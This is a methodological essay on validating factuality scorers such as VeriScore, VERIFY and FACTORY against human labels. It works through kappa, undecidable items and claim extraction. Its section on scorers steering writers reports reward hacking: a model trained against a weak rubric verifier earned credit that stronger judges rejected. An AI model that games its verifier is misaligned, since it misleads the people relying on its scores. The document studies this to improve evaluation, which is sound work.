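The paper also gives no tables of counts like the two-by-two table earlier, so the direction of the disagreements is unknown. On the assumptions above, there were only eight or nine disagreements per system. Suppose VeriScore wrongly accepted the sentence in five of the baseline's nine disagreements and in all eight of EWE's. Kappa would be the same as if the errors had been mixed, but VeriScore would overrate EWE much more than the baseline, which is what the human evaluation was supposed to check.

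The paper doesn't report how well the annotators agreed with each other either, so there is no human agreement figure to compare VeriScore's kappas with. It may have been impossible to calculate one, because six people produced 120 annotations, or 20 each, and if they all labelled different sentences, there are no pairs of human labels to compare. If some sentences got several labels, the 95 usable labels cover fewer than 95 sentences, and the intervals above are too narrow. In either case, the study treats the six people as a single rater, so any difference in strictness between them counts as disagreement with VeriScore.

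### When the scorer also steers the writer

Researchers in machine translation met this problem earlier, because translation systems often use an automatic quality metric to choose among candidate translations. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where the metric that judges the output has also influenced it. The interference is indirect if the metric influenced the model's training, for instance by filtering the data, and direct if it is used to choose among outputs while the system is running. In EWE the interference is direct, since EWE uses VeriScore's verdict to decide whether to keep a sentence.

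In one of their experiments, a model wrote 20 candidate translations of each English sentence into Chinese, and COMET, a neural network that grades translations, picked the best. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. Two simpler metrics measure overlap with a human translation. The one that counts shared characters fell from 43.2 to 39.8, and the one that counts shared words fell from 44.5 to 40.2. COMET and the character-based metric moved in the same direction for about 63% of the sentences, but for roughly a third, COMET scored the new translation higher and the character-based metric did not. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, so this alone wouldn't prove that COMET was wrong, but Pombal and colleagues found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores. An earlier study, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), had also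 found that metrics trained on human ratings mostly correlated less with human judgement once a system optimised for them.

A scorer can also pass a test on ordinary text and then do badly on text that a model has adapted to it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of criteria, and the model earned reward for every criterion that a verifier judged its answer to meet. Before training, they compared candidate verifiers with a panel of three stronger models on the untrained model's answers. The weak verifier they chose agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while the strong one agreed on 92% in both fields.

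During training, they measured how many of the criteria the model had newly earned credit for since the last checkpoint were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain. An agreement study on the untrained model's answers would therefore have been little help in judging how far to trust the weak verifier later. Chen and colleagues were right to test VeriScore on EWE's own sentences as well as the baseline's.

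If we can assume balanced labels, VeriScore agreed with people on 81 to 83% of the sentences in the EWE study. That is close to the weak verifier's figure in medicine, though the tasks and judges differ too much for the comparison to mean a lot. EWE also puts far less pressure on its scorer. It doesn't train the model, it rewrites a sentence only once, and the rewrite usually draws on new evidence, whereas COMET could only choose among existing translations. Rewriting may raise the score even without new evidence. When Chen and colleagues removed all the fact-checker's text from the memory and only had the model try again after a failed sentence, the VeriScore F1 still rose slightly.

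### From agreement to a more factual text

Even a perfectly stable kappa would not show how much more factual EWE's text is. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, 600 of them factual, and a scorer mislabels 20% of both the factual and the nonfactual sentences. The model rewrites each sentence the scorer rejects once, and each rewrite has the same 60% chance of being factual.

| Sentences | First drafts | After one rewrite |
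|---|---|---|
| Accepted and factual | 480 | 691 |
| Accepted but nonfactual | 80 | 115 |
| Rejected but factual | 120 | 53 |
| Rejected and nonfactual | 320 | 141 |
| **All accepted** | 560 | 806 |
| **All factual** | 600 | 744 |

Rewriting raises the share of factual sentences from 60% to 74%, a gain of 14 percentage points. The scorer's estimate rises by 25 points, from 56% to 81%. It goes from slightly too low to too high because the scorer can label nonfactual sentences as factual after rewriting, even if it caught them the first time.

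Suppose people label a sample in which half of the sentences come from the accepted ones and half from the rejected ones. About 86% of the accepted sentences and 27% of the rejected ones are factual, both before and after the rewriting. In a sample divided like this, kappa is the difference between these two shares, so it is 0.58 for both the first drafts and the rewritten text. A researcher could not tell from the unchanged kappa that the scorer had exaggerated the improvement.

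The exaggeration follows a simple rule. Let a be the share of accepted sentences that are factual and r the share of rejected sentences that are factual. If both stay the same while the scorer accepts more sentences, then

gain in factual sentences = (a − r) × gain in accepted sentences

In the example this gives 0.584 × 24.6 = 14.4 points. For a scorer with a kappa of 0.65 on an evenly divided sample, a gain of 10 points in accepted sentences would correspond to a gain of 6.5 points in factual ones. This calculation applies if VeriScore's verdicts are as reliable on EWE's text as on the baseline's, which is the best case for Chen and colleagues' argument. A higher share of accepted sentences then does mean a more factual text, but the share of factual sentences rises by less than the share of accepted ones.

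The comparison therefore depends on VeriScore being equally reliable for both systems, and the human evaluation is too small to establish that. For example, if VeriScore accepts 60% of the baseline's sentences, and 85% of the accepted and 20% of the rejected sentences are factual, then 59% of the baseline's sentences are factual overall. If VeriScore accepts 70% of EWE's sentences with the same reliability, 65.5% of EWE's sentences are factual. But if only 76% of EWE's accepted sentences are factual, the total is again about 59%, and EWE's output is no more factual than the baseline's. On a sample split evenly between accepted and rejected sentences, kappa would then be 0.56 instead of 0.65, a difference that would be hard to detect with 47 labels per system.

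### What a direct comparison would take

The more direct approach is to compare the human labels and ignore VeriScore's verdicts. Annotators would label sentences from both systems' answers to the same prompts, without knowing which system wrote each sentence. Researchers would then compare the share of each system's sentences labelled factual.

The labels from the EWE study can't serve this purpose as they stand. Because Chen and colleagues drew the same number of sentences from each group, samples from a very accurate system and a poor one would contain about the same mix of good and bad sentences. Weighting could correct this. For each system, one would multiply the share of sentences that people call factual in each group by that group's share of the system's full output, then add the results. VeriScore has already sorted the sentences into groups, so finding the weights takes no extra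 work. With so few labels in each group, though, the estimates would be very rough.

A simple random sample of 47 sentences per system would do little better, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the difference between systems. A study would need nearly 1,500 sentences from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% factual sentences. EWE's lead in precision on the 50 LongFact prompts was only 1.4 points, and confirming a difference that small would take many times more sentences.

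A larger sample wouldn't remove errors that the annotators share with the system. EWE gives the model Google results, VeriScore checks the model's claims against Google results, and the annotators search Google, so one mistaken page can cause the same error in all three. To avoid this, at least some labels would have to come from people who check the claims against independent sources.

Later work at Meta has made the question more pressing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as part of the reward for training a small Llama model, and its average precision on six benchmarks, again by VeriScore, rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. For training they wrote a faster version of the scorer that runs on a different language model, and they kept the original for the final evaluation. They present this as partial evidence that the model hasn't just adapted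 to one particular judge. It is a sensible precaution but a limited one, because both versions extract claims in the same way and check them against Google results, so they probably share many errors. (In translation, Pombal and colleagues found that interference from one metric also inflated the scores of related metrics.)

The study has no human validation because of the cost, for which it cites FActScore's figure of $4 per response. It acknowledges that the model might have learned VeriScore's quirks by training against it. But at eight sentences per biography, 1,500 sentences per system would require about 190 biographies, so labelling the output of two systems would cost roughly $1,500. Longer answers cost more to check, and a real study would need more sentences because those from the same answer share mistakes. Even at several times that price, human labels would be a modest expense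 for a project that trained on dozens of Nvidia H100 processors.

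## Undecidable items: three ways to count them

Chen and colleagues dropped the 25 labels marked "unable to decide". They could also have counted them as nonfactual or kept them as a third category. This choice can change kappa by 0.2 on the same labels, and the best choice depends on why the annotators couldn't decide.

### Why an item is undecidable

The graphics cards in this table come from a real answer. The other examples are invented.

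| Reason | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | "I hope this helps with your essay." | The text |
| Vagueness | The difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small" | The text and the labelling rules |
| Partial support | Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903 and celebrated with oysters | How finely one divides the text, and the search |
| No evidence found | Curie's landlady in Paris came from Lyon | The search |
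| Conflicting evidence | One page dates an appointment to 2008, another to 2009 | The search and the sources |
| The annotator gives up | A correct but very technical sentence about polonium | The annotator |

No search could make the sentence about the essay true or false. Even a perfect search wouldn't resolve vagueness either. The two cards have bandwidths of 448 and 360 gigabytes per second, but an annotator who knows both figures may still be unsure whether a 24% advantage is small. Only a rule for what counts as small would settle it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined, from ambiguity, where there is too little context. "She won the best actress award" is ambiguous on its own, but an annotator who can see the whole answer will usually know who "she" is and which award it was.

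"No evidence found" often reflects the limits of the search more than the claim itself. For *FEVER* (2018), annotators checked a large set of claims against Wikipedia. Experts redid 1% of the data with no suggested time limit, looking for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The ordinary annotators had found 72% of what the experts found. Some claims that seemed to have no evidence probably had some, but this doesn't mean that 28% of the verdicts were wrong, because a claim can have several pieces of evidence. Conflicting evidence can also reflect a limited search. For example, a better source will often settle the date of an appointment, though sometimes the surviving records do disagree.

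Partial support usually disappears when one splits the sentence into claims. The Nobel Prize then has support and the oysters have no evidence.

Annotators may also skip an item for reasons that have little to do with the item. In the dissertation *Comparison studies on agreement coefficients with emphasis on missing data*, de Raadt notes that a rater may decline to rate something because the right category is missing or because the rater doesn't fully understand a category. A single "unable to decide" button records every reason as the same answer, and asking annotators for the reason would take one more click.

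### The same 120 sentences, counted three ways

The invented table in the background section had 95 sentences and a kappa of 0.62. Suppose the annotator had actually read 120 sentences and left 25 undecided. Scorer A, which always labels a sentence "factual" or "nonfactual", labeled 15 of the 25 factual and 10 nonfactual. All the counts in this example are also invented.

| | Scorer A: factual | Scorer A: nonfactual | Total |
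|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: factual** | 42 | 10 | 52 |
| **Human: nonfactual** | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| **Human: undecided** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| **Total** | 65 | 55 | 120 |

Dropping the undecided row restores the original table and its kappa of 0.62. This kappa measures how well the scorer agrees with a person who has reached a verdict, and does not cover the other 21% of the sentences.

Counting the undecided sentences as nonfactual merges the second and third rows:

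| | Scorer A: factual | Scorer A: nonfactual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: factual** | 42 | 10 | 52 |
| **Human: nonfactual or undecided** | 23 | 45 | 68 |
| **Total** | 65 | 55 | 120 |

Counting undecidable items as unsupported gives an observed agreement of 87/120 = 0.725 and an expected agreement of 0.494, so kappa is 0.46. Kappa then measures how well the scorer separates sentences that a person could confirm from the rest. This rule suits someone who wants to publish only confirmed sentences, and it works for claims without evidence. Min and colleagues built it into FActScore's instructions, and a 2026 audit of VeriScore also merges "Cannot tell from evidence" with "unsupported". The rule works badly for sentences that make no claim, because it counts a disagreement when the scorer doesn't reject "I hope this helps with your essay", even though the scorer has made no factual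 mistake.

With "undecided" as a third category, the scorer has to recognise the undecidable sentences as well. Scorer A never does, so it matches the person on 77 of 120 sentences, or 0.642. Expected agreement is

(52 × 65 + 43 × 55 + 25 × 0) / 120² = 0.399

and kappa is 0.40. Scorer A could not have done very well on this test. Even if it had matched the person on all 95 decided sentences, its kappa would have been only 0.65.

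Scorer B gives the same labels as Scorer A on the 95 decided sentences, but it can also label a sentence as containing no claim. Of the 25 undecided sentences, it labels 18 as containing no claim, 4 as factual and 3 as nonfactual.

| | Scorer B: factual | Scorer B: nonfactual | Scorer B: no claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: factual** | 42 | 10 | 0 | 52 |
| **Human: nonfactual** | 8 | 35 | 0 | 43 |
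| **Human: undecided** | 4 | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| **Total** | 54 | 48 | 18 | 120 |

Observed agreement is 95/120 = 0.792, expected agreement is 0.370, and the three-way kappa is 0.67. The two scorers compare as follows (for Scorer B, the middle row also counts its "no claim" verdicts as nonfactual):

| Treatment of undecided sentences | κ, Scorer A | κ, Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.62 | 0.62 |
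| Count them as nonfactual | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Keep them as a third category | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Dropping the undecided sentences makes the scorers look identical, although Scorer A gives a verdict on 25 sentences that the annotator thought were undecidable. A real scorer will do the same if it counts sentences without claims as factual by default.

The three-way kappa also has a weakness, because it mixes the ability to spot claims with the ability to check them. Scorer B is no better at checking facts than Scorer A. If the sample had contained 60 more greetings, and the person and Scorer B had both recognised every one, Scorer B's kappa would have risen to 0.78 even though it had checked no more facts correctly. The safest option is to publish the full table of counts so that readers can calculate whichever version they need.

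### When dropping items biases kappa

*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) points out that calculating kappa from the available ratings assumes the missing ones are missing completely at random. Here, that would mean annotators were no more likely to skip one sentence than another. Annotators who skip a sentence because it is hard break this assumption, and many of the same sentences are probably hard for the scorer too.

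The size of the bias depends on what the annotators would have answered if forced to choose. If they had called half of the 25 sentences factual, independently of Scorer A's verdicts, kappa on all 120 sentences would be 0.49. It would be 0.70 if every forced answer matched Scorer A's verdict and 0.28 if none did. The 0.62 figure is therefore compatible with anything from poor to good agreement on the full set, and only further work on the 25 sentences can narrow the range.

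Simulations offer some support for dropping undecidable items. In *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) compared three versions of Cohen's kappa by how well each recovered the value for the complete data. Ratings went missing completely at random in some simulations and followed one non-random pattern in others. Dropping incomplete items worked well enough in both situations that they recommended it, whereas treating missing ratings as a regular category often gave heavily biased estimates.

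But their target was the kappa that the raters would have reached with every rating in place. That target makes sense for a sentence about Curie's landlady, which is true or false whether or not anybody finds the evidence. "I hope this helps with your essay" has no missing rating to recover, because "no claim" is the correct label, and dropping the sentence discards that label. The recommendation also covers one particular non-random pattern of missing ratings, which may differ from the pattern left by annotators who skip the hardest items.

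Italy's research assessments faced a similar problem when evaluators compared ratings based on citation data with those of expert reviewers, and some ratings were inconclusive. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) warns that deleting these items ignores how many there were. One alternative it considers, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, keeps the incomplete items when estimating how often each rater uses each label. This makes almost no difference for Scorer A, which labeled 54% of all 120 sentences factual and 53% of the 95 decided ones, and kappa is still 0.62. Gwet's version improves the estimate of chance agreement, but it cannot show whether the scorer would have agreed with the person on the undecided sentences.

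### FactBench: a scorer that can answer "undecidable"

In *FactBench* (2024, presented at the ACL conference in 2025), Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues built VERIFY, a scorer with its own "undecidable" verdict. They used it to pick the 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations that had drawn the most false or inconclusive statements from the models.

In VERIFY, the language model Llama 3 70B does all the judging. It splits an answer into statements, sorts them by type, and discards questions, instructions, disclaimers and similar text, so most text without a claim never reaches the verifier. It keeps objective statements and statements that may be subjective or depend on context, such as "The RTX 3060 is a powerful GPU". VeriScore's extractor should leave out this second type. The model then rewrites each remaining statement to make sense on its own and searches Google in five rounds,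 using the results of each round to improve the next query.

Finally, the model summarises the evidence and chooses a verdict. "Supported" means that the evidence directly supports or strongly implies the statement. "Unsupported" means that the evidence contradicts it, a much narrower definition than VeriScore's. If the evidence is insufficient for either, the verdict is "undecidable". In one example, a model had written that "Prompt Engineering" is a platform for testing prompts. VERIFY labelled this statement "unsupported", since prompt engineering is a method, but labelled another statement, about which companies' models the platform supports, "undecidable".

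VERIFY's verdicts go into a hallucination score. Let US be the number of unsupported statements, UD the number of undecidable ones and V the number of all the statements that VERIFY checked:

H = (US + α·UD) / √V, with α = 0.5

An undecidable statement counts as half an error. Suppose an answer has 25 statements, of which 19 are supported, 2 unsupported and 4 undecidable. Its hallucination score is (2 + 0.5 × 4) / √25 = 0.8. An answer four times as long with the same proportions would score 1.6, because the errors quadruple while the square root of the number of statements doubles. Unlike a share of false statements, the score depends on answer length, so comparing it between models with answers of different lengths can mislead.

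Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also report factual precision, in which an undecidable statement counts as a full error. In the 25-statement answer, precision is 19/25, or 0.76. Dropping the four undecidable statements would raise it to 19/21, or 0.90.

To inform the choice of α, two annotators checked 570 statements that VERIFY had found undecidable. They agreed on 85.5% of them, and 57% turned out to be factual. For most of the statements, then, evidence existed, but VERIFY failed to find it or misinterpreted it. The factual share was 68% for GPT-4o but only 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, so using an α of 0.5 for every model penalizes GPT-4o too heavily. In a later test that varied α in steps of 0.1, each step kept at least 91% of the selected prompts. Small changes in α therefore have little effect on the selection, but the replacements can add up between 0.1 and 1.

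The weight on undecidable statements can even change which model looks more factual. The 405-billion-parameter Llama had fewer unsupported statements than the 70-billion one but more undecidable ones. On the prompts of moderate difficulty its precision was lower, at 75.1% against 75.8%, yet its hallucination score was slightly better, at 0.70 against 0.71. (Differences in answer length may have contributed.)

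Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the larger one's use of adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known". Both models recommended the same guidebook to the Debian operating system. The smaller one called it a guidebook of Debian basics, which VERIFY accepted. The larger one called it "a solid foundation", which VERIFY labelled "undecidable" after finding a reviewer who liked the book but wanted more depth. They found this pattern in the 30 cases where the two models' precision differed most, which are not typical. A separate classifier did mark 9.4% of the larger model's statements as subjective, against 7.5% for the smaller one. Vague wording of this kind is little evidence that the larger model knows less.

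### What the human labels in FactBench can test

For the comparison with human annotators, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used 40 prompts on different topics and four models' answers to each. VERIFY split the 160 answers into 4,467 statements. Three fluent English speakers labelled the statements, two for each answer, and made two decisions about every statement.

The annotators decided whether each statement was "independent", meaning that it could be understood and checked on its own. Both said yes for 82.6% of the statements, with a kappa of 0.53. They also labelled each statement "Factual" if web evidence supported it, or "Other" if the evidence refuted it or they couldn't determine the answer. They agreed on 85.9% of these labels, with a kappa of 0.57. These two figures imply an expected agreement of about 0.67, which would result if both annotators called roughly 79% of the statements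 factual.

The human label "Other" covers both "unsupported" and "undecidable", so it can't be used to test whether VERIFY can distinguish false statements from unproven ones, which is the main thing VERIFY adds to earlier scorers. The final human label was "Factual" only if both annotators chose it, so every disagreement became "Other". If the two annotators used the labels at equal rates, they had disagreed about roughly half of the statements with a final label of "Other".

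The main accuracy test used only the statements that both annotators had called independent, which also drops hard items. On these, the rival scorer Factcheck-GPT was generally more accurate than VERIFY. Adding the remaining statements cut its average lead to 0.6 percentage points. When the search finds nothing, Factcheck-GPT falls back on its language model's knowledge, while VERIFY labels the statement "undecidable", which counts as "Other". Most statements in these answers are true, so leaning towards "Factual" raises accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of a scorer's accuracy on "Factual" and on "Other" items, removes this advantage, and on that measure VERIFY beat the other methods by an average of 15.7%.

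VERIFY also correlated best with the human labels across whole answers, and its lead was clearest in the "Other" category. But scores can correlate without agreeing on individual statements, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report no kappa between VERIFY and people to compare with the annotators' 0.57.

### When both labels are defensible

Vague claims make kappa harder to interpret even if nobody marks them undecidable. An annotator may think that "relatively small" could fairly count as either factual or nonfactual, but still have to choose one. Kappa then partly measures whether the scorer breaks ties the same way the annotator does.

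Suppose that, of 100 claims, 40 are clearly factual, 40 are clearly nonfactual and 20 are defensible either way. The annotator labels the 20 factual. A strict scorer judges all 80 clear claims correctly but labels the 20 nonfactual, and its kappa with the annotator is 0.62. A lenient scorer gets 5 of the clear claims wrong but labels the 20 factual, and its kappa is about 0.90. Anyone choosing by kappa would pick the lenient scorer, even though the strict scorer makes no mistakes on the clear claims.

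In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for language models that rate other models' output, including the verifiers in factuality scorers. They call an item indeterminate if a rater could reasonably give it more than one rating. They propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every label that could reasonably apply, instead of forcing them to choose one.

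Forced choices can't be converted back into response sets. Suppose 60% of annotators label a claim factual. Perhaps 60% are sure it is factual and 40% are sure it isn't, or perhaps 20% are sure it is factual and the other 80% accept both labels and split evenly between them. Both cases produce the same forced labels, but the share of annotators who would accept "factual" is 60% in the first and 100% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered only if the instructions fully specify what to do when several labels seem right, for example with a "Maybe" option that raters must use in exactly that case.

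One method compares human annotators with a judge model by the share of each side's response sets that contain each label. It averages the squared error over all items, and a good judge has a low average. If 90% of the human sets contain "factual" and 40% contain "nonfactual", and the judge's shares are 70% and 50%, the squared error on that item is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

The experiments covered 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency, relevance and toxicity, and nine commercial models in the final version. Guerdan and colleagues ranked the models by various measures of agreement with people, including Cohen's kappa, then tested how well the top-ranked model filtered out bad content and estimated how common a property is. Judges chosen by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, forced-choice ratings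 put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first for toxicity and Mistral Small seventh. By response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

These are the worst cases, and the rankings didn't always change. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Cohen's kappa and the direct test led to the same choice of model.

Guerdan and colleagues also simulated the human response sets, because the public datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed that some fraction of the raters who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis for a range of fractions. For the judge models, they measured this fraction directly by prompting for both forced choices and response sets ten times per item. For the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the model. So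 the models break ties very differently from one another, and the simulations show how much harm this would do if people differ from the models to a similar degree. How often human fact-checkers consider both labels defensible in factuality data is still an open question.

Finding out would not be expensive, since in the simulations 100 items with both a forced choice and a response set were enough to correct most of the error in the remaining forced choices. Response sets take annotators more effort, though, and Guerdan and colleagues expect them to cost more per item. A factuality study would also need to keep "both labels are defensible" separate from "no claim" and "no evidence found", because an annotator who accepts both labels has read the evidence and reached a conclusion.

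## VeriScore and FACTORY: labelling claims instead of sentences

A label on a whole sentence doesn't show which claim failed, and an annotator and a scorer can agree on it for different reasons, as in the Marie Curie example. Labelling each claim separately removes both problems, but annotators can only label claims that have been extracted. In practice the scorer extracts them, so the annotators may never see the claims it missed.

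### From claim errors to sentence errors

The more claims a sentence contains, the more likely a verifier is to wrongly reject it. If the verifier rejects 5% of true claims, independently, it rejects 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of four-claim sentences in which every claim is true. Wrong acceptances become rarer as the number of claims grows, because the verifier has to accept every claim in the sentence. The table assumes that 90% of claims are true, independently of one another, and that the verifier also accepts 40% of false claims.

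| Claims per sentence | True sentences rejected | Nonfactual sentences accepted | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 91.5% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 85.1% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 18.5% | 31% | 77.1% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 34% | 22% | 72.9% | 0.44 |

Every row uses the same verifier. As the number of claims per sentence rises from one to four, observed agreement falls by 14 percentage points. Kappa falls by only 0.04, because nonfactual sentences become more common and this lowers expected agreement too. The same verifier can therefore agree with annotators on 92% of claims but only 77% of sentences.

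Real errors are rarely independent. If a search for an obscure person finds nothing, the verifier will probably reject all four claims in a sentence about that person. If errors always came in fours like this, it would reject only 5% of the true sentences. If no two errors ever fell in the same sentence, it would reject 20%, so the figure of 18.5% is close to the worst case. EWE rewrites a whole sentence when one claim fails, so its users should care about the sentence figure, while factual precision depends on the claims.

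### VeriScore's own tests with people

Song and colleagues tested VeriScore's extractor and verifier separately in 2024. To test the extractor, three annotators read 120 texts from eight sources, including Wikipedia articles, short stories and answers to history questions. With each text they saw two lists of claims in random order, one from VeriScore's prompts and one from SAFE's, and chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgements, and were hesitant in 19 of the 26 judgements where they chose SAFE's.

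To save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's last step, which deletes irrelevant claims. The step might not have helped much. When they ran it on five texts, it deleted 11% of the claims, and more than half of those were relevant.

VeriScore reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 for the annotators' choices, but this value depends on how the labels are named. All three annotators agreed on 99 texts and split two to one on the other 21, so the share of agreeing pairs is (99 + 21/3) / 120 = 0.883. If the labels are "list 1" and "list 2", each comes up about half the time because the order was random, so expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.77. If the labels are "VeriScore" and "SAFE", expected agreement is 0.87 and kappa drops to 0.13. The annotators shared a strong preference for VeriScore but seldom agreed on which texts were the exceptions.

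For the verifier, three annotators judged 320 claims from the same Google results the program would see. All three labelled 50 claims, and each labelled another 90 alone. All three agreed on 41 of the shared 50, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73. One disagreement was about whether a regulation aimed at "protection of the general population" supports a claim about public health. Across all 320 claims, the annotators judged 55% supported, fewer than 3% contradicted, and the rest inconclusive.

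Song and colleagues then gave the same claims and search results to four language models. They chose GPT-4o, which unlike the others did better with three labels than with two. After merging its labels into two, they report an F1 of 0.841 on supported claims and 0.731 on unsupported ones. They don't give a kappa, but the human annotators had called 176 of the 320 claims supported, and only one table of counts fits all these figures:

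| | GPT-4o: supported | GPT-4o: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: supported** | 169 | 7 | 176 |
| **People: unsupported** | 57 | 87 | 144 |
| **Total** | 226 | 94 | 320 |

GPT-4o and the human annotators have an observed agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.58. This is somewhat lower than the annotators' kappa of 0.73 with each other, though that figure covers three labels and only 50 claims. When GPT-4o erred, it mostly accepted claims it should have rejected. It accepted 40% of the claims that people had rejected and rejected only 4% of those they had accepted, so it put factual precision at 71% instead of 55%.

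This test is also easier than real use because the annotators and the model read the same ten snippets. If the search missed a good source, both were likely to call the claim unsupported, so their labels would agree despite the failed search.

Song and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the small model that replaced it as extractor. The two models gave identical output for 131 of 300 test items. For the other 169, two of the researchers independently chose the better output or marked the choice as hard. They agreed on 106, with a kappa of 0.43. The researchers took the low kappa as a sign that the outputs were similar in quality. That is plausible, since two people comparing nearly equal lists will often disagree, but vague criteria could also produce a low kappa.

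### FACTORY: people search for themselves

*FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later Meta study, gave annotators much more freedom. It built a set of 10,156 difficult questions for testing long answers. Four of its six authors had also worked on EWE. The researchers had language models write questions about Wikipedia topics, then kept those on which Llama models scored below 60% precision, as measured by a version of VeriScore that searched a fixed collection of documents. Human editors corrected or rejected the remaining questions. A "hard" split contains 421 questions on which Claude and GPT models reached only about 50%.

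The researchers used VeriScore to help pick the questions, so some may have looked difficult only because its search found too little evidence. They therefore used human labels for their main results. They tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and gave each one 20 retrieved passages with every question. They then drew 100 sentences at random from each model's answers.

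The 25 annotators saw each sentence together with the claims that a program had extracted from it. They could edit the claims to match the sentence before searching the web and labelling each claim supported, unsupported or inconclusive. A sentence took about 12 minutes. By VeriScore's count, GPT-4's answers to LongFact prompts contain two claims per sentence or slightly more. At that rate, each claim would have taken five or six minutes. FActScore's annotators, who only had to consult Wikipedia, needed about 15 seconds per claim.

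| Prompts | Factual precision according to people |
|---|---|
| LongFact | about 90% |
| FactBench, hard tier | about 85% |
| FACTORY | about 75% |
| FACTORY, hard split | about 60% |

A sample of 100 sentences is enough to show a fall from 90% to 60% but not to rank the six models. If the claims in a sentence tend to be right or wrong together, the margin of error for one model on the hard split is about 10 percentage points. The lower score on FactBench may also have little to do with difficult facts. Chen and colleagues found words such as "best" and "top" in 16% of its hard prompts, and evidence for an opinion is difficult to find.

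The abstract describes the other 40% of claims on the hard split as not factual. According to the introduction, people could find no support for these claims online, which is a weaker finding. The annotators had separate labels for unsupported and inconclusive claims, but the study doesn't report how many claims got each label.

It also doesn't report how well the annotators agreed with each other or with VeriScore. The second figure would have required no extra human work, because running VeriScore's verifier on the claims that people had already labelled would have produced a kappa for four sets of prompts of increasing difficulty. Chen and colleagues say that VeriScore works best with its small trained extractor and GPT-4o as verifier, the combination they used in a follow-up experiment, but they don't publish the comparison.

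Such a test would have been useful because a lenient verifier inflates scores most on difficult questions. Suppose GPT-4o accepts 96% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones, as it did in 2024. Answers with a true precision of 90% would then score 90%, because the few errors in each direction cancel, but answers with a true precision of 60% would score 73%. The measured gap between LongFact and the hard split would shrink from 30 points to 17.

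### Claims that never reach the annotators

The annotators who preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's didn't count what the lists left out, but Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) counted such omissions in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They used 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot and had three annotators mark which of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round and rose to 0.72 in the final round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. They marked 63% of the sentences as factual.

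Metropolitansky and Larson then ran several extractors, including their own method, Claimify, on GPT-4o. They split each sentence into separate pieces of information and checked how many of the verifiable pieces appeared in the extracted claims.

| | VeriScore | SAFE | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that follow from the text | 99.2% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| Factual sentences with at least one claim | 67.8% | 99.5% | 93.9% |
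| Other sentences correctly left alone | 97.9% | 6.5% | 88.3% |
| Verifiable pieces of information covered | 56.1% | 87.4% | 87.6% |

VeriScore almost never invents a claim or extracts one from a sentence of advice or opinion, but it skips a third of the factual sentences and captures little more than half of the verifiable information. SAFE errs in the other direction, extracting something from nearly every sentence. Some of VeriScore's omissions may reflect a stricter definition of what is verifiable. The coverage figure also depends on a language model's judgements of which pieces of information the claims captured, although the researchers agreed with 97% of those judgements in a sample of 80 sentences.

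If the claims VeriScore misses are as accurate as the ones it extracts, factual precision doesn't change. But suppose VeriScore covers 56% of an answer's information, and 90% of that is correct, while only 60% of the rest is correct. The answer's precision is then 77%, but annotators who label only the extracted claims will still put it at 90%. Their agreement with the verifier would be the same in either case.

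Extraction can also remove context that a claim needs. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence mentions that John Smith supported government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles, but the extracted claim is only that John Smith supports government regulations. A search might find that he opposes regulating healthcare, and the verifier would then reject a claim that was true in context. To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o add all the missing context to each claim and checked both versions against Google results. For VeriScore's claims, the added context changed 7.4% from supported to unsupported and 4.5% from unsupported to supported.

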